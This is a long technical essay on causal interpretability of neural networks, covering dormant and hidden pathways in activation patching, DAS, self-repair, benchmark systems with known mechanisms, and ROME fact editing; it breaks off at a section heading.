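A patch along v = (d + m)/√2 combines a disconnected direction d, which varies with the input, with a dormant direction m. Let X be the projection of the state on v, and Y the difference between the logits of the two names. The patch sets X, replacing the value that earlier layers computed. It changes the state only along v, so it can affect Y only through X. The base input is the same with and without the patch, so no other cause of Y differs. All four conditions hold and Y changes, so X causes Y. By the same criterion, m is also a cause, because setting it to an unusual value changes Y.

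However, the third condition fails if researchers describe the patch as an intervention on the block's record of the name order. In ordinary runs only d carries that record, and the patch affects the output through m, which bypasses d. By Woodward's criterion, the patch therefore proves a causal relation in the network, but the usual interpretation of the patch does not meet the criterion.

Under the criterion, something can be a cause even if it never varies on its own. A sprinkler valve that has never opened is still a cause of whether the floor gets wet, because opening it would wet the floor. That answer is right if we want to know what could happen in the building, but the valve doesn't explain why the floor is wet today.

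### Craver's test for parts of a mechanism

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposes a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether something belongs to the mechanism of a behaviour. The candidate must be a part of the system, some intervention on the part must change the behaviour, and some intervention on the behaviour must change what the part does. For example, a brain region probably belongs to the mechanism of recall if damaging it impairs recall and asking people to recall something activates it. Craver adds that these changes must be possible under the conditions relevant to the explanation.

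The dormant direction m is part of the network, and moving the state far enough along m changes the answer, but the state doesn't move that far on IOI sentences. If those sentences are the relevant conditions, m fails the second requirement. It also fails the third, because switching the order of the names barely changes the state's position along m. The disconnected direction d fails the second requirement because moving the state along d alone never affects the output. So neither direction belongs to the mechanism.

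However, the mixture v passes Craver's test. Changing the name order changes the projection on v, and replacing that projection with its value from another ordinary run changes the answer. The variation comes from d, and the influence on the output comes from m. Makelov and colleagues gave nearly the same two requirements for a patch to work, and showed that unrelated directions can each meet one of them. To exclude v, Craver's test must also require that the part influence the output through the same variation that the behaviour produces in it.

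Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised a more general objection in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness* (2016). A behaviour consists of what the parts do, so nobody can change the behaviour without changing some part at the same time. An intervention on the whole therefore affects the parts directly, not only through the whole, which violates Woodward's third condition. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed. Woodward later loosened his definition to allow changes that necessarily occur together, but their objection still makes the top-down half of Craver's test weaker evidence than it seems.

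Researchers usually change a language model's behaviour by changing its input, which alters states all over the network. The fact that d varies with the name order is therefore no evidence that d helps to produce the answer. The patch along v is also fat-handed, because it moves the state along d and m at once. But d and m aren't a whole and its part, so researchers can patch them separately, and neither patch alone has an effect. Taking the objection seriously therefore leads to rejecting v, at least for anyone who accepts d and m as the parts to test.

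### Whether ordinary inputs produce the patched states

Wu and colleagues argued that interchange interventions operate, by construction, on the set of states that inputs produce. If that were true, no patch could move a dormant direction to an unusual value. A whole-state patch does stay within this set at the patched location, because it copies a state from an actual run. But the rest of the network still holds values from the base run, so the overall combination may be new.

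In a subspace patch, only the copied projection has to come from an actual run. The toy network turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x), so the possible states form a line. Patching the supposedly illusory direction from x′ into x gives

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

which is on that line only if x and x′ are equal.

Patching the third neuron also moves the state off the line of ordinary states, and moves it further than patching the illusory direction does. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), which is √8 (about 2.83) from the nearest ordinary state. Patching the illusory direction gives (3, 2, 1), which is √6 (about 2.45) away. Choosing the patch with the more natural result would therefore mean choosing the wrong direction by Makelov and colleagues' standard.

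The illusory patch also stands out because it sets the second neuron, which is otherwise always 0, to 2. But this too depends on describing the state by its neurons. Every ordinary state also has the value 0 along the direction (−1, 1, 1)/√3. The illusory patch keeps that value at 0, while the patch of the third neuron raises it to about 2.31.

Such departures are hard to avoid. Satchel Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of states that fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that patching single coordinates always keeps states inside a convex set only if the set is a box with its sides along the coordinate axes, where every combination of the coordinates' values can occur.

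Under Woodward's second condition, an ideal intervention overrides the usual causes of a variable. If those causes make two variables vary together, overriding them produces combinations that don't otherwise occur. Producing such combinations isn't simply a defect, because forbidding all of them would rule out many of the experiments that can tell the two variables apart.

Grant and colleagues also measured the departures in language models. They tested adding the average difference between two classes of states, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching with Boundless DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the ordinary states than comparable groups of ordinary states were from each other. The researchers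 stress that this doesn't make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't undermine the claim that the experiment is meant to support. The clearest case is a change that doesn't affect the output of later layers. If a layer's output depends only on the sign of some coordinate, for example, changing that coordinate from 3 to 1 leaves the output the same, even if no input would produce the new combination of coordinates. The same change could still be harmful if the claim is about individual weights inside that layer.

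A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway and someone then presents the result as evidence about the ordinary mechanism. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a state (h1, h2, h3, h4) that feeds three units:

- Unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network outputs class A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two ordinary states. To turn B into A, the intervention adds the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

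| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B state, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B state, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the intervention, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the intervention, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
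| Average A state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention changes both B states to A. On the first, it works through unit 3, which no ordinary state activates. On the second, it works through unit 1, as the first A state does. So the same intervention can work through a hidden pathway on one input and an ordinary unit on another.

As a check, Grant and colleagues propose moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of ordinary A states. The first B state then no longer counts as A. They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the change. But for both altered states, the nearest mixture is the average A state, whose sum is 0. The check therefore also undoes the successful intervention that used an ordinary unit, so it can't distinguish the two interventions in this example.

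A hidden pathway can also have effects that the original test doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a value supplied by the context. After the intervention, the first B state counts as A when this value is below 0.75 and as C when it is above. No ordinary state counts as C unless the value exceeds 1.25. The intervention would therefore appear to succeed in an experiment that tried only values below 0.75.

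### Keeping patched states close to ordinary ones

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS training. For each patch, the simpler causal model specifies which values its variables should have afterwards. The training then penalises the patched state for differing from the average of ordinary states that have those values. In a Boundless DAS experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

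They also tried a version that applies the penalty only to the dimensions that matter for the output and drops the usual training objective. They tested it on artificial states with two meaningful dimensions, ten classes and 16 dimensions of noise. The earth mover's distance was 0.032 with ordinary DAS and 0.007 with the new version, while IIA was 0.997 and 0.9988 respectively. The new version also did better when they trained a direction on some classes and tested it on others. Differences in divergence during training accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the other classes.

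Grant and colleagues describe this as a first step, since a smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. The target can also be poor, as in the example with three units, where the average of the two A states doesn't count as A.

Liu and Chen provide stronger evidence that distance is the wrong thing to measure. In their models with artificial hidden pathways, they compared successful patches that needed a pathway with successful patches that didn't. They calculated how often a distance measure would rank a patch that needed the pathway as less natural than one that didn't, where guessing would score 0.5. On the task of choosing "he" or "she", two distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so the patches that needed a hidden pathway tended to be closer to ordinary states. Neither measure averaged more than 0.62 on any task. Liu and Chen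 suggest that a small change may be enough to change the decision through a hidden pathway, while the ordinary mechanism often needs a larger one.

Their check on later neurons works better. It holds each neuron within its usual range and measures how much of the decision margin disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when just the combination of their values was unusual.

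The researchers also penalised unusual later activity during DAS training in GPT-2 Small. On the "he" or "she" task with the more visible pathways, the share of successes that relied mainly on such a pathway fell from at least 98.5 per cent to less than 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. So DAS could find the ordinary mechanism once the penalty discouraged the easier route. But when they blocked DAS from using the subspace that carried the real signal, it still sometimes succeeded, and at least 92 per cent of those successes relied on a hidden pathway.

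The same restriction produced the first suspicious cases in an unmodified model. On the task of choosing a singular or plural verb, 49 of 154 successes in Qwen2.5-7B depended on later neurons going outside their ordinary ranges, while none of 2,232 comparable successes in Pythia-6.9B did. Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates, partly because later layers may compensate when the test restricts their neurons, which would distort the result.

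### Mechanisms that act only after damage

Such compensation is a problem for any rule that excludes pathways that are inactive in ordinary runs. In the IOI circuit, Backup Name Mover Heads hardly move the name to the output until researchers disable the usual heads. They could count as a hidden pathway under Grant and colleagues' definition, since an intervention activates them, but researchers generally regard them as a real feature of the network.

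McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which usually lower this logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

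Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may sometimes break components and so reward robustness. Later studies of compensation include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024).

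McGrath and colleagues describe two simple ways a removal can have no effect. Let the output be y = x + f, where x equals the input u in ordinary runs.

- In erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0.
- In self-repair, f is 0 while x equals u, and becomes u if someone sets x to 0. The output is u either way.

Setting x to 0 leaves the output unchanged in both cases, so the experiment can't show what x was doing. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that works in the intact network or the one that takes over, and suggest that theories of actual causation could help. These theories are about what caused a particular outcome, and a common test is to change one variable while keeping others at their actual values.

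In self-repair, this means setting x to 0 while keeping f at 0. The output falls from u to 0, so x produced the ordinary answer and the backup contributed nothing. In erasure, setting x to 0 while keeping f at −u changes the output from 0 to −u, so both parts were at work and their contributions cancelled.

In an intact run, the dormant direction m gets the same result as the backup, because giving m another ordinary value while keeping everything else fixed changes almost nothing. But when researchers disable the usual heads, the network's own later layers produce a replacement, whereas m's unusual value comes from the patch. Nobody has shown that the network, intact or damaged, would ever produce that value on an IOI sentence. Backup behaviour also seems to depend on training, while DAS could find a usable direction even in an MLP block with random weights.

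### Parts that oppose each other

Erasure occurs in ordinary runs too. The Negative Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit make the right name less likely, and late MLP blocks in the Chinchilla model partly undo the effects of attention layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured what each layer adds to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. They report that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's contribution tends to point partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity is about −0.2, and some pairs of layers reach −0.4. For independent random vectors with as many dimensions as Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, it would almost never fall below −0.1.

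The models learn this opposition during training. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5 per cent of its training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent. It is also a response to the earlier layer. When the researchers strengthened one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more, roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output sometimes pointed in the same direction as the removed contribution, which resembles self-repair.

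Patrawala and colleagues then calculated how a layer responds to small changes along the fifty directions in which the previous layer's contribution was largest. These directions account for at least 15 per cent of that contribution's variance. One group had a response close to −1, the value at which the layer removes the change completely. Another had a response of around +0.5, which means that the layer strengthened the change. The researchers suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the inappropriate ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

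These results weaken one reason for dismissing the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small. Makelov and colleagues thought it unlikely that strong signals often cancel almost exactly, but trained networks seem to contain many signals that one layer writes and the next removes. But the results did not show this pattern in GPT-2. Also, when one layer corrects another, it receives the earlier layer's contribution through the residual stream and responds to it. In the MLP block, the two supposed signals would cancel within a single matrix multiplication, so no later component would receive one without the other.

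### Subspaces that exist but cancel

Makelov and colleagues took the possibility of cancelling subspaces seriously. They cited negative heads as a precedent and admitted that explanations in terms of whole components don't automatically take priority over explanations in terms of subspaces. Their model of the illusion even provides the subspaces, namely the sum and the difference of the two original directions:

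v₊ = (d + m)/√2 and v₋ = (d − m)/√2.

Suppose an ordinary state has the value a along d and 0 along m. Its projection on both v₊ and v₋ is then a/√2. The down-projection W_out ignores d, so the two parts contribute

(a/2) W_out m and −(a/2) W_out m

to the block's output. They cancel exactly, and a patch along v₊ alone upsets the balance.

Grant and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely in practice. In their example, the output is h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4, and the first two coordinates are always equal, so they ordinarily cancel and the last two determine the output. Yet copying only h2 from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) changes the output from 1 to −1, the same as the source's output. For the first two coordinates to cancel on every input, they argue, the weights that produce h1 would have to be an exact multiple of the weights that produce h2, unless the inputs vary in only a few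 dimensions.

That improbability is a good reason to doubt that two neurons cancel, but it doesn't apply to v₊ and v₋. These directions exist whenever a disconnected and a dormant direction do, and they cancel without any further coincidence. But "two signals cancel" only restates the original description, "d varies while m stays at 0", in different coordinates, so both predict the same result for every patch.

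The effects of opposing layers and heads can vary separately, unlike the projections on v₊ and v₋. In Llama-3.1-8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted an average of 12.4 corrections between neighbouring layers for a newline and 7.6 for the word "sustainability". How much of a contribution survives therefore depends on the input, and an explanation that left out either of the opposing components would miss this. The projections on v₊ and v₋ are equal on every ordinary input while m is dormant, so explaining an ordinary run doesn't require treating them as two signals.

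Defenders of cancelling subspaces could therefore look for ordinary inputs on which the two projections differ and the output changes accordingly. If they found some, the cancellation would be specific to IOI sentences, and the two subspaces might have separate effects on other text. For the actual MLP direction, the answer is a matter of degree, since its readable part wasn't perfectly dormant and had a small effect when patched alone.

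### Capacities and operating mechanisms

Both sides of the original dispute can be right if they are making different claims. A network has a capacity if some change to its state would produce an effect, and one successful patch proves this, whatever happens in ordinary runs. The evidence supports Wu and colleagues' claim of latent causal structure in this sense.

Calling something a mechanism of a given behaviour is a stronger claim. The part must take different values across that behaviour's inputs, and those differences must affect the output by the route the explanation describes. The effect doesn't have to be visible in the total output, because another part may oppose it. By this standard, the Negative Name Mover Heads belong to the mechanism of IOI even though they work against the right answer. So does the direction in the residual stream that the S-Inhibition Heads write to and the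 Name Mover Heads read. The backup heads are mostly a capacity of the intact model, but they become part of the operating mechanism when researchers disable the usual heads.

The MLP direction is a capacity of GPT-2 Small. Apart from its small readable effect, the evidence doesn't show that it is a mechanism of IOI, because a patch has to convert variation that doesn't affect the output into movement along a dormant direction, along which the state barely varies across IOI sentences. This conclusion applies only to IOI sentences. If other text moves the state along the dormant direction and changes the model's answer, that direction is part of the mechanism for that text.

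## Tests on systems whose mechanism is already known

Researchers have no known correct explanation of a trained language model to check against, so they can't count how often a method finds a false one. They can do this in a system built to work in a known way. In such tests, explanations that the builders consider wrong can still score well on several common measures, including IIA. But the builders decide what counts as wrong, sometimes by adopting one side's position in the dispute.

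### Networks built around a program

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. The program might count, for each number in a list, how many others are smaller. The network does what the program prescribes. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that, unlike in a trained network, most of its weights and activations are zero, so a method that works on it may fail on ordinary networks.

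Researchers can also train a network to have the causal structure of a given program. In interchange intervention training, they choose which component should hold each of the program's variables. They then copy that component's activations from one run into another and adjust the network's weights, which distributed alignment search (DAS) does not change, until the output matches the program's prediction. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained this way could reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent while components with no role in the program still affected the output.

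For example, suppose the program computes V = 3x and then outputs V + 2. A network could have three hidden units, h1 = 3x, h2 = x and h3 = −x, and output h1 + h2 + h3 + 2. If we run the network on x = 1 but replace h1 with its value from x = 5, the output is 15 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 17, which matches the program's output when V is replaced in the same way. But replacing h2 instead changes the output from 5 to 9, although h2 doesn't correspond to any variable in the program.

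The two extra units cancel each other, like the x − x in the original dispute over the MLP direction. Gupta and colleagues added a training penalty that applies when patching a component with no role in the intended mechanism changes the output. They used this stricter training to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. One has a simplified IOI circuit, and the others have the structure of compiled programs. The penalty removes cancelling components, but it can't remove cancelling subspaces within a component, because the patches copied whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

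Even these networks may not match their programs perfectly. Replacing the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages had no effect, but replacing them with zeros did for some components. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits aren't entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeros an unreliable test. The networks also have unusually small gradients, possibly because of the strict training, and this could disadvantage methods that rely on gradients.

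### What DAS finds in them

Gupta and colleagues left testing DAS to future work, because testing it properly requires networks with known subspaces. The closest tests so far have had mixed results. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, linear maps could identify which of two algorithms a network had been trained to use. But DAS often relied on the hidden pathways that Liu and Chen planted in language models.

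Liu and Chen's study also shows how a test can favour a particular method. One kind of planted pathway consists of new units that are always zero in ordinary runs. Their check on later neurons switches these units off, which is almost the same as how they decide whether a patch depended on a pathway, so they treat this case as a sanity check. The original check did badly on pathways whose neurons all stay within their usual ranges. For these, they tried a version that first moves the activations towards similar ordinary ones. It scored 0.73 to 0.85 in both Pythia models and for verbs in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.48 for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, where guessing would give 0.5.

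Other benchmarks use ordinary language models and variables that researchers expect to find in them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) reports that DAS located these variables best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods in a later competition on the same benchmark. A method scores well on this benchmark when its patches change the output as expected, which flexible maps can achieve even in untrained networks. A higher score could therefore come from a more flexible map rather than a better account of the model.

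### Which measures recognise a wrong explanation

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas of interacting particles, predator and prey populations, a microprocessor simulated at the transistor level, and a compiled transformer. For each system, the researchers wrote down an accepted explanation and specified which part of the system corresponds to each variable in the explanation. They then made incorrect versions of the explanation, for example by changing a rule or linking a variable to the wrong part.

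A measure was supposed to give correct explanations an error of at most 0.10 and incorrect ones an error of at least 0.15, but these thresholds were chosen after the scores had been seen. Measures based on causal abstraction were best at separating correct explanations from incorrect ones. Measures that compare ordinary outputs, or test what information the system's states contain, were less reliable.

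The researchers' own measure, causal abstraction error (CAE), sets variables of the explanation to random values, puts the system into a matching state, and compares the results. It also overwrites parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, which should change nothing if those parts are irrelevant. For a thin gas, the error was 0.023 for the ideal gas law and 0.014 for the van der Waals equation, which also accounts for the size and attraction of the particles. When the gas was out of equilibrium, both errors rose to about 0.59.

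IIA did worse in six small systems designed to expose particular mistakes. The incorrect explanations all fit ordinary behaviour.

| What the system does | What the incorrect explanation claims | IIA | CAE without omitted parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A hidden resource affects the number of prey | Only the starting populations matter | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| 2. y = m or (exactly one of a and b) | y = m | Misses | Misses | Detects |
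| 3. m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| 4. m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| 5. y is true if m is at least 2 | y is true if m is at least 1 | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| 6. m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | y = 3x + 2 | Misses | Detects | Detects |

The third system shows how IIA can miss an error. Copying m from an input of 5 sets m to 10 in the system and 15 in the explanation, and both then give z = 13. CAE can instead set m to 6 in both, which gives z = 9 in the system and z = 7 in the explanation. But if the alignment map multiplied the system's m by 1.5, the explanation would be exactly right. Its only error is using the wrong units, which matters only if the explanation specifies what each value of m means, and DAS usually doesn't specify this.

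Two of the IIA results are hard to reconcile with its definition. In the fifth system, inputs produce only m = 0 or m = 2, and the two rules agree on both values, so copying m from another run shouldn't reveal the error. IIA revealed it anyway, which may be due to random noise in the variables. In the sixth system, copying m from an input of 1 into an input of 0 gives y = 5, while the explanation predicts y = 2. IIA should detect this error, so its reported failure is probably due to how the study implemented it.

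How we judge the explanations of the second and fifth systems also depends on what we think an explanation should cover. The second system has a backup path that acts only when someone disturbs a or b, and the explanation of the fifth is wrong only about a value that no input produces. Both explanations are wrong about what their systems could do. But "y = m" correctly describes the second system's ordinary runs, where the path through a and b is an unused capacity, like a dormant direction.

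Every measure has trouble detecting rare errors. In compiled transformers that rank numbers, the researchers tested an explanation that fails only when the first number is the smallest. It therefore fails on one of every ℓ lists of length ℓ, and detecting the error reliably took about 2.5ℓ interventions. Similarly, if an explanation fails in one case in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

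### Explanations that hold for some inputs

Li and colleagues developed their bucketing method to find which inputs an explanation of a neural network works for. An average over all inputs can hide this, just as an average over thin and dense gases would hide that the ideal gas law explains thin gases well and dense ones badly. They first discard inputs that the network gets wrong. They then connect two inputs in a graph if patching between them works as predicted in both directions, and look for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of the possible connections exist. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

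They tried this on a version of GPT-2 Small that they had trained to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3", where o1, o2 and o3 each come from comparing two tokens. DAS found an early location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "o1 and o2" was true, which suggests that the location held only o3.

The score fits this account. A patch that copies only o3 gives the wrong answer when the source's o3 is false and the two inputs differ in "o1 and o2". Each of the three variables is true half the time. If they are independent, the inputs differ in "o1 and o2" in 3/8 of random pairs, so the patch fails in ½ × 3/8 = 3/16 of all pairs. The expected IIA is therefore 1 − 3/16 ≈ 0.81, close to the measured score.

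In a more realistic task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements about people filling containers with drinks, then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position. Only 24 per cent of input pairs were connected, and the hypothesis held mainly for the first three statements and the last one. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features selected new inputs on which IIA was 98 per cent.

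But a high score within a group may not show that a subspace holds the proposed variable. Li and colleagues also tested a subspace that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. IIA was 14.3 per cent overall but about 98 per cent within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. When the source and base cities share a language, the predicted answer doesn't change, so a patch that did nothing would also succeed. They conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

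Bucketing inputs keeps researchers from mistaking a partial explanation for a general one. But it can't show that patches work through the network's own mechanism, because a hidden pathway that worked for all inputs in a group would connect those inputs just as well.

### Guarantees for a score

A score can also mislead by chance, especially if researchers check it as the results come in and stop testing when it looks good. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid only if they chose the number of tests in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after each test. The probability that all these intervals contain the true average is at least 95 per cent.

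One way to construct such a sequence resembles betting. To test whether the true average could be 0.90, start with a capital of 1 and, after each test with score B, multiply it by

1 + λ(B − 0.90),

where the stake λ depends only on earlier results. If the average really is 0.90, the capital has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, so researchers can reject 0.90 if it does. For example, if every score were 0.972 and the stake were always 0.5, the largest allowed, the capital would grow by 3.6 per cent per test and reach 20 after 85 tests.

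Asiaee applied this to circuits for IOI in GPT-2 Small. Each test ran the model on an altered prompt but restored the circuit's activations from the original prompt. On average, a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2 per cent of the lost logit difference. Certifying an average of at least 90 per cent took 102 tests, and certifying at least 95 per cent took 357. A simpler method that ignores how much the scores vary needed 1,875 tests for the 90 per cent guarantee.

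However, a circuit of only three Name Mover Heads also qualified for the 90 per cent guarantee after 110 tests. These heads depend on a signal from earlier heads, so they can't be the whole mechanism. The guarantee is about how much of the behaviour a set of heads restores, and several sets can restore nearly all of it.

The guarantee also depends on how many units each intervention swaps. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee kept a random half of the 512 units in one layer and compared the reduced network with the original. When each test swapped about a tenth of the remaining units between two images, the networks agreed 95.4 per cent of the time, and 249 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90 per cent. When each test swapped about half of them, the networks agreed only 52.1 per cent of the time. Swapping few units probably leaves most answers unchanged,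 so even a network reduced at random will often agree with the original.

Certification protects against errors from small samples and from stopping at a convenient point. Asiaee says it doesn't establish whether the chosen abstraction captures the causal structure of interest.

### When the replacement values decide the ranking

Researchers often score a circuit by replacing the signals from the rest of the network and measuring how much the output changes. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits gets the better score. They took ten known circuits from InterpBench and four from earlier studies of language models, then swapped some of their parts for others, keeping the size constant. They counted a circuit as better if it gave the intact network's answer more often on new prompts.

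The score worked well on InterpBench when the replacement signals came from other prompts. When one of the two circuits was the known one, it ranked the worse circuit higher in at most 9.3 per cent of comparisons, and the average loss never exceeded 0.34 percentage points. When the replacements were zeros, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7 per cent of comparisons on one task. The circuits it ranked higher on that task gave the network's answer 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the alternatives.

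This is good evidence against using zeros, but weaker evidence for using signals from other prompts. Geng and colleagues also used such signals to decide which circuit was better, so the two rankings were likely to agree. Their comparison measures how well a circuit reproduces answers under that intervention, and a circuit can reproduce them without working the way the original network does.

### From built systems to language models

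The compiled transformer is the only neural network among Méloux and colleagues' ten main systems, and its explanation covers only the input tokens and the output ranks. The study therefore doesn't test whether any measure detects an incorrect claim about a network's hidden activations. At most two of the ten systems have parts that the explanation leaves out, so the evidence for testing such parts comes mainly from the small systems in the table.

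CAE would also be difficult to use on a language model. It requires a list of the internal states that correspond to each value of a variable, and DAS provides only a subspace. An explanation of one behaviour also leaves out most of the model, and replacing everything it leaves out with noise would probably destroy the behaviour. Noise could also activate dormant directions, which would count against even a correct explanation of ordinary runs.

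*Position* (2026) lists assumptions that studies using activation patching often leave unstated, including that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits. Someone who built a network can check these assumptions against its design, but researchers studying a trained language model can usually test them only with further experiments.

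Failures are also harder to interpret in trained models than in compiled networks, where researchers can look up which variables the network uses and where and how it stores them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit sums. In two versions of a model, the best patches gave the exact predicted answer for only 1.6 and 12.5 per cent of 64 new pairs. They did little better on the pairs used to select them, so poor generalisation can't be the main reason for the low scores. The models may not use a separate carry variable, or the search may have covered the wrong place or the wrong kind of subspace.

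Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test for interpretability methods, because a method that fails on such small networks is unlikely to work on large ones. Success on these networks is less informative because each performs a single task. A language model's state contains information about many other things, which gives a search more unrelated differences to exploit.

### More than one correct program

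A compiler guarantees that a network carries out a particular program, but another program may describe the network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found small networks in which two different algorithms passed every test. If DAS found a second algorithm in a compiled network, a benchmark would count it as an error, even if the interventions supported both algorithms equally well.

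Excluding an alternative algorithm is difficult in Li and colleagues' logical task, because "(o1 and o2) or o3" and "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)" give the same answers. The researchers conclude that their network uses the first, because they found its intermediate variables one after another. This is good evidence that the network can follow that algorithm, but excluding the second would require showing that its intermediate variables, "o1 or o3" and "o2 or o3", fail the same tests.

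Two explanations can both be correct when they make nearly the same predictions. The ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation both describe a low-density gas well, and experiments at higher densities show which is more general. Experiments like these can't settle every dispute, such as the one over the three-neuron toy network. Both sides knew every weight and agreed about every patch, but the weights don't determine what counts as a variable.

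## What depends on the answer in practice

Some interpretability researchers would judge the field more by whether its interventions work than by whether the explanations behind them are true. This standard is easiest to defend when the aim is to change a model's behaviour, and harder when researchers want to find out where the model computes something, predict what it will do on unfamiliar inputs, or assure others that it is safe.

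### Rewriting one fact

Fact editing is the best-studied attempt to change behaviour this way. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of whole-state patching, to investigate where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They ran the model on a prompt, ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name, then copied states from the clean run into the noisy one to see which ones restored the right answer.

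Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

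They tested this idea with a method for changing the weights, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats W_out, the down-projection of an MLP block, as a memory that turns a key (the hidden activations for a subject) into a value (the block's output). An edit has three steps:

1. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings, and average the hidden activations at the name's last token. This gives the key k.
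2. Search by gradient descent for a block output t that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change W_out so that it turns k into t and disturbs other inputs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W_out + a bᵀ, with b = C⁻¹k and a = (t − W_out k)/(b·k).

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how hidden activations ordinarily vary. For any hidden state x, the edit adds (b·x)a to the block's output. The added vector always lies along a, and its size depends on how far x extends along b. When x = k, the added vector equals t.

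Suppose W_out has a single row, (2, 1), k is (1, 1) and C is the identity matrix. The old value is 3. To make it 7, we need b = (1, 1) and a = (7 − 3)/2 = 2, so the new row is (4, 3). It maps k to 7 and still maps (1, −1) to 1.

On a standard set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 99.8 per cent of the time after a ROME edit.

### Edits in layers where tracing does not find the fact

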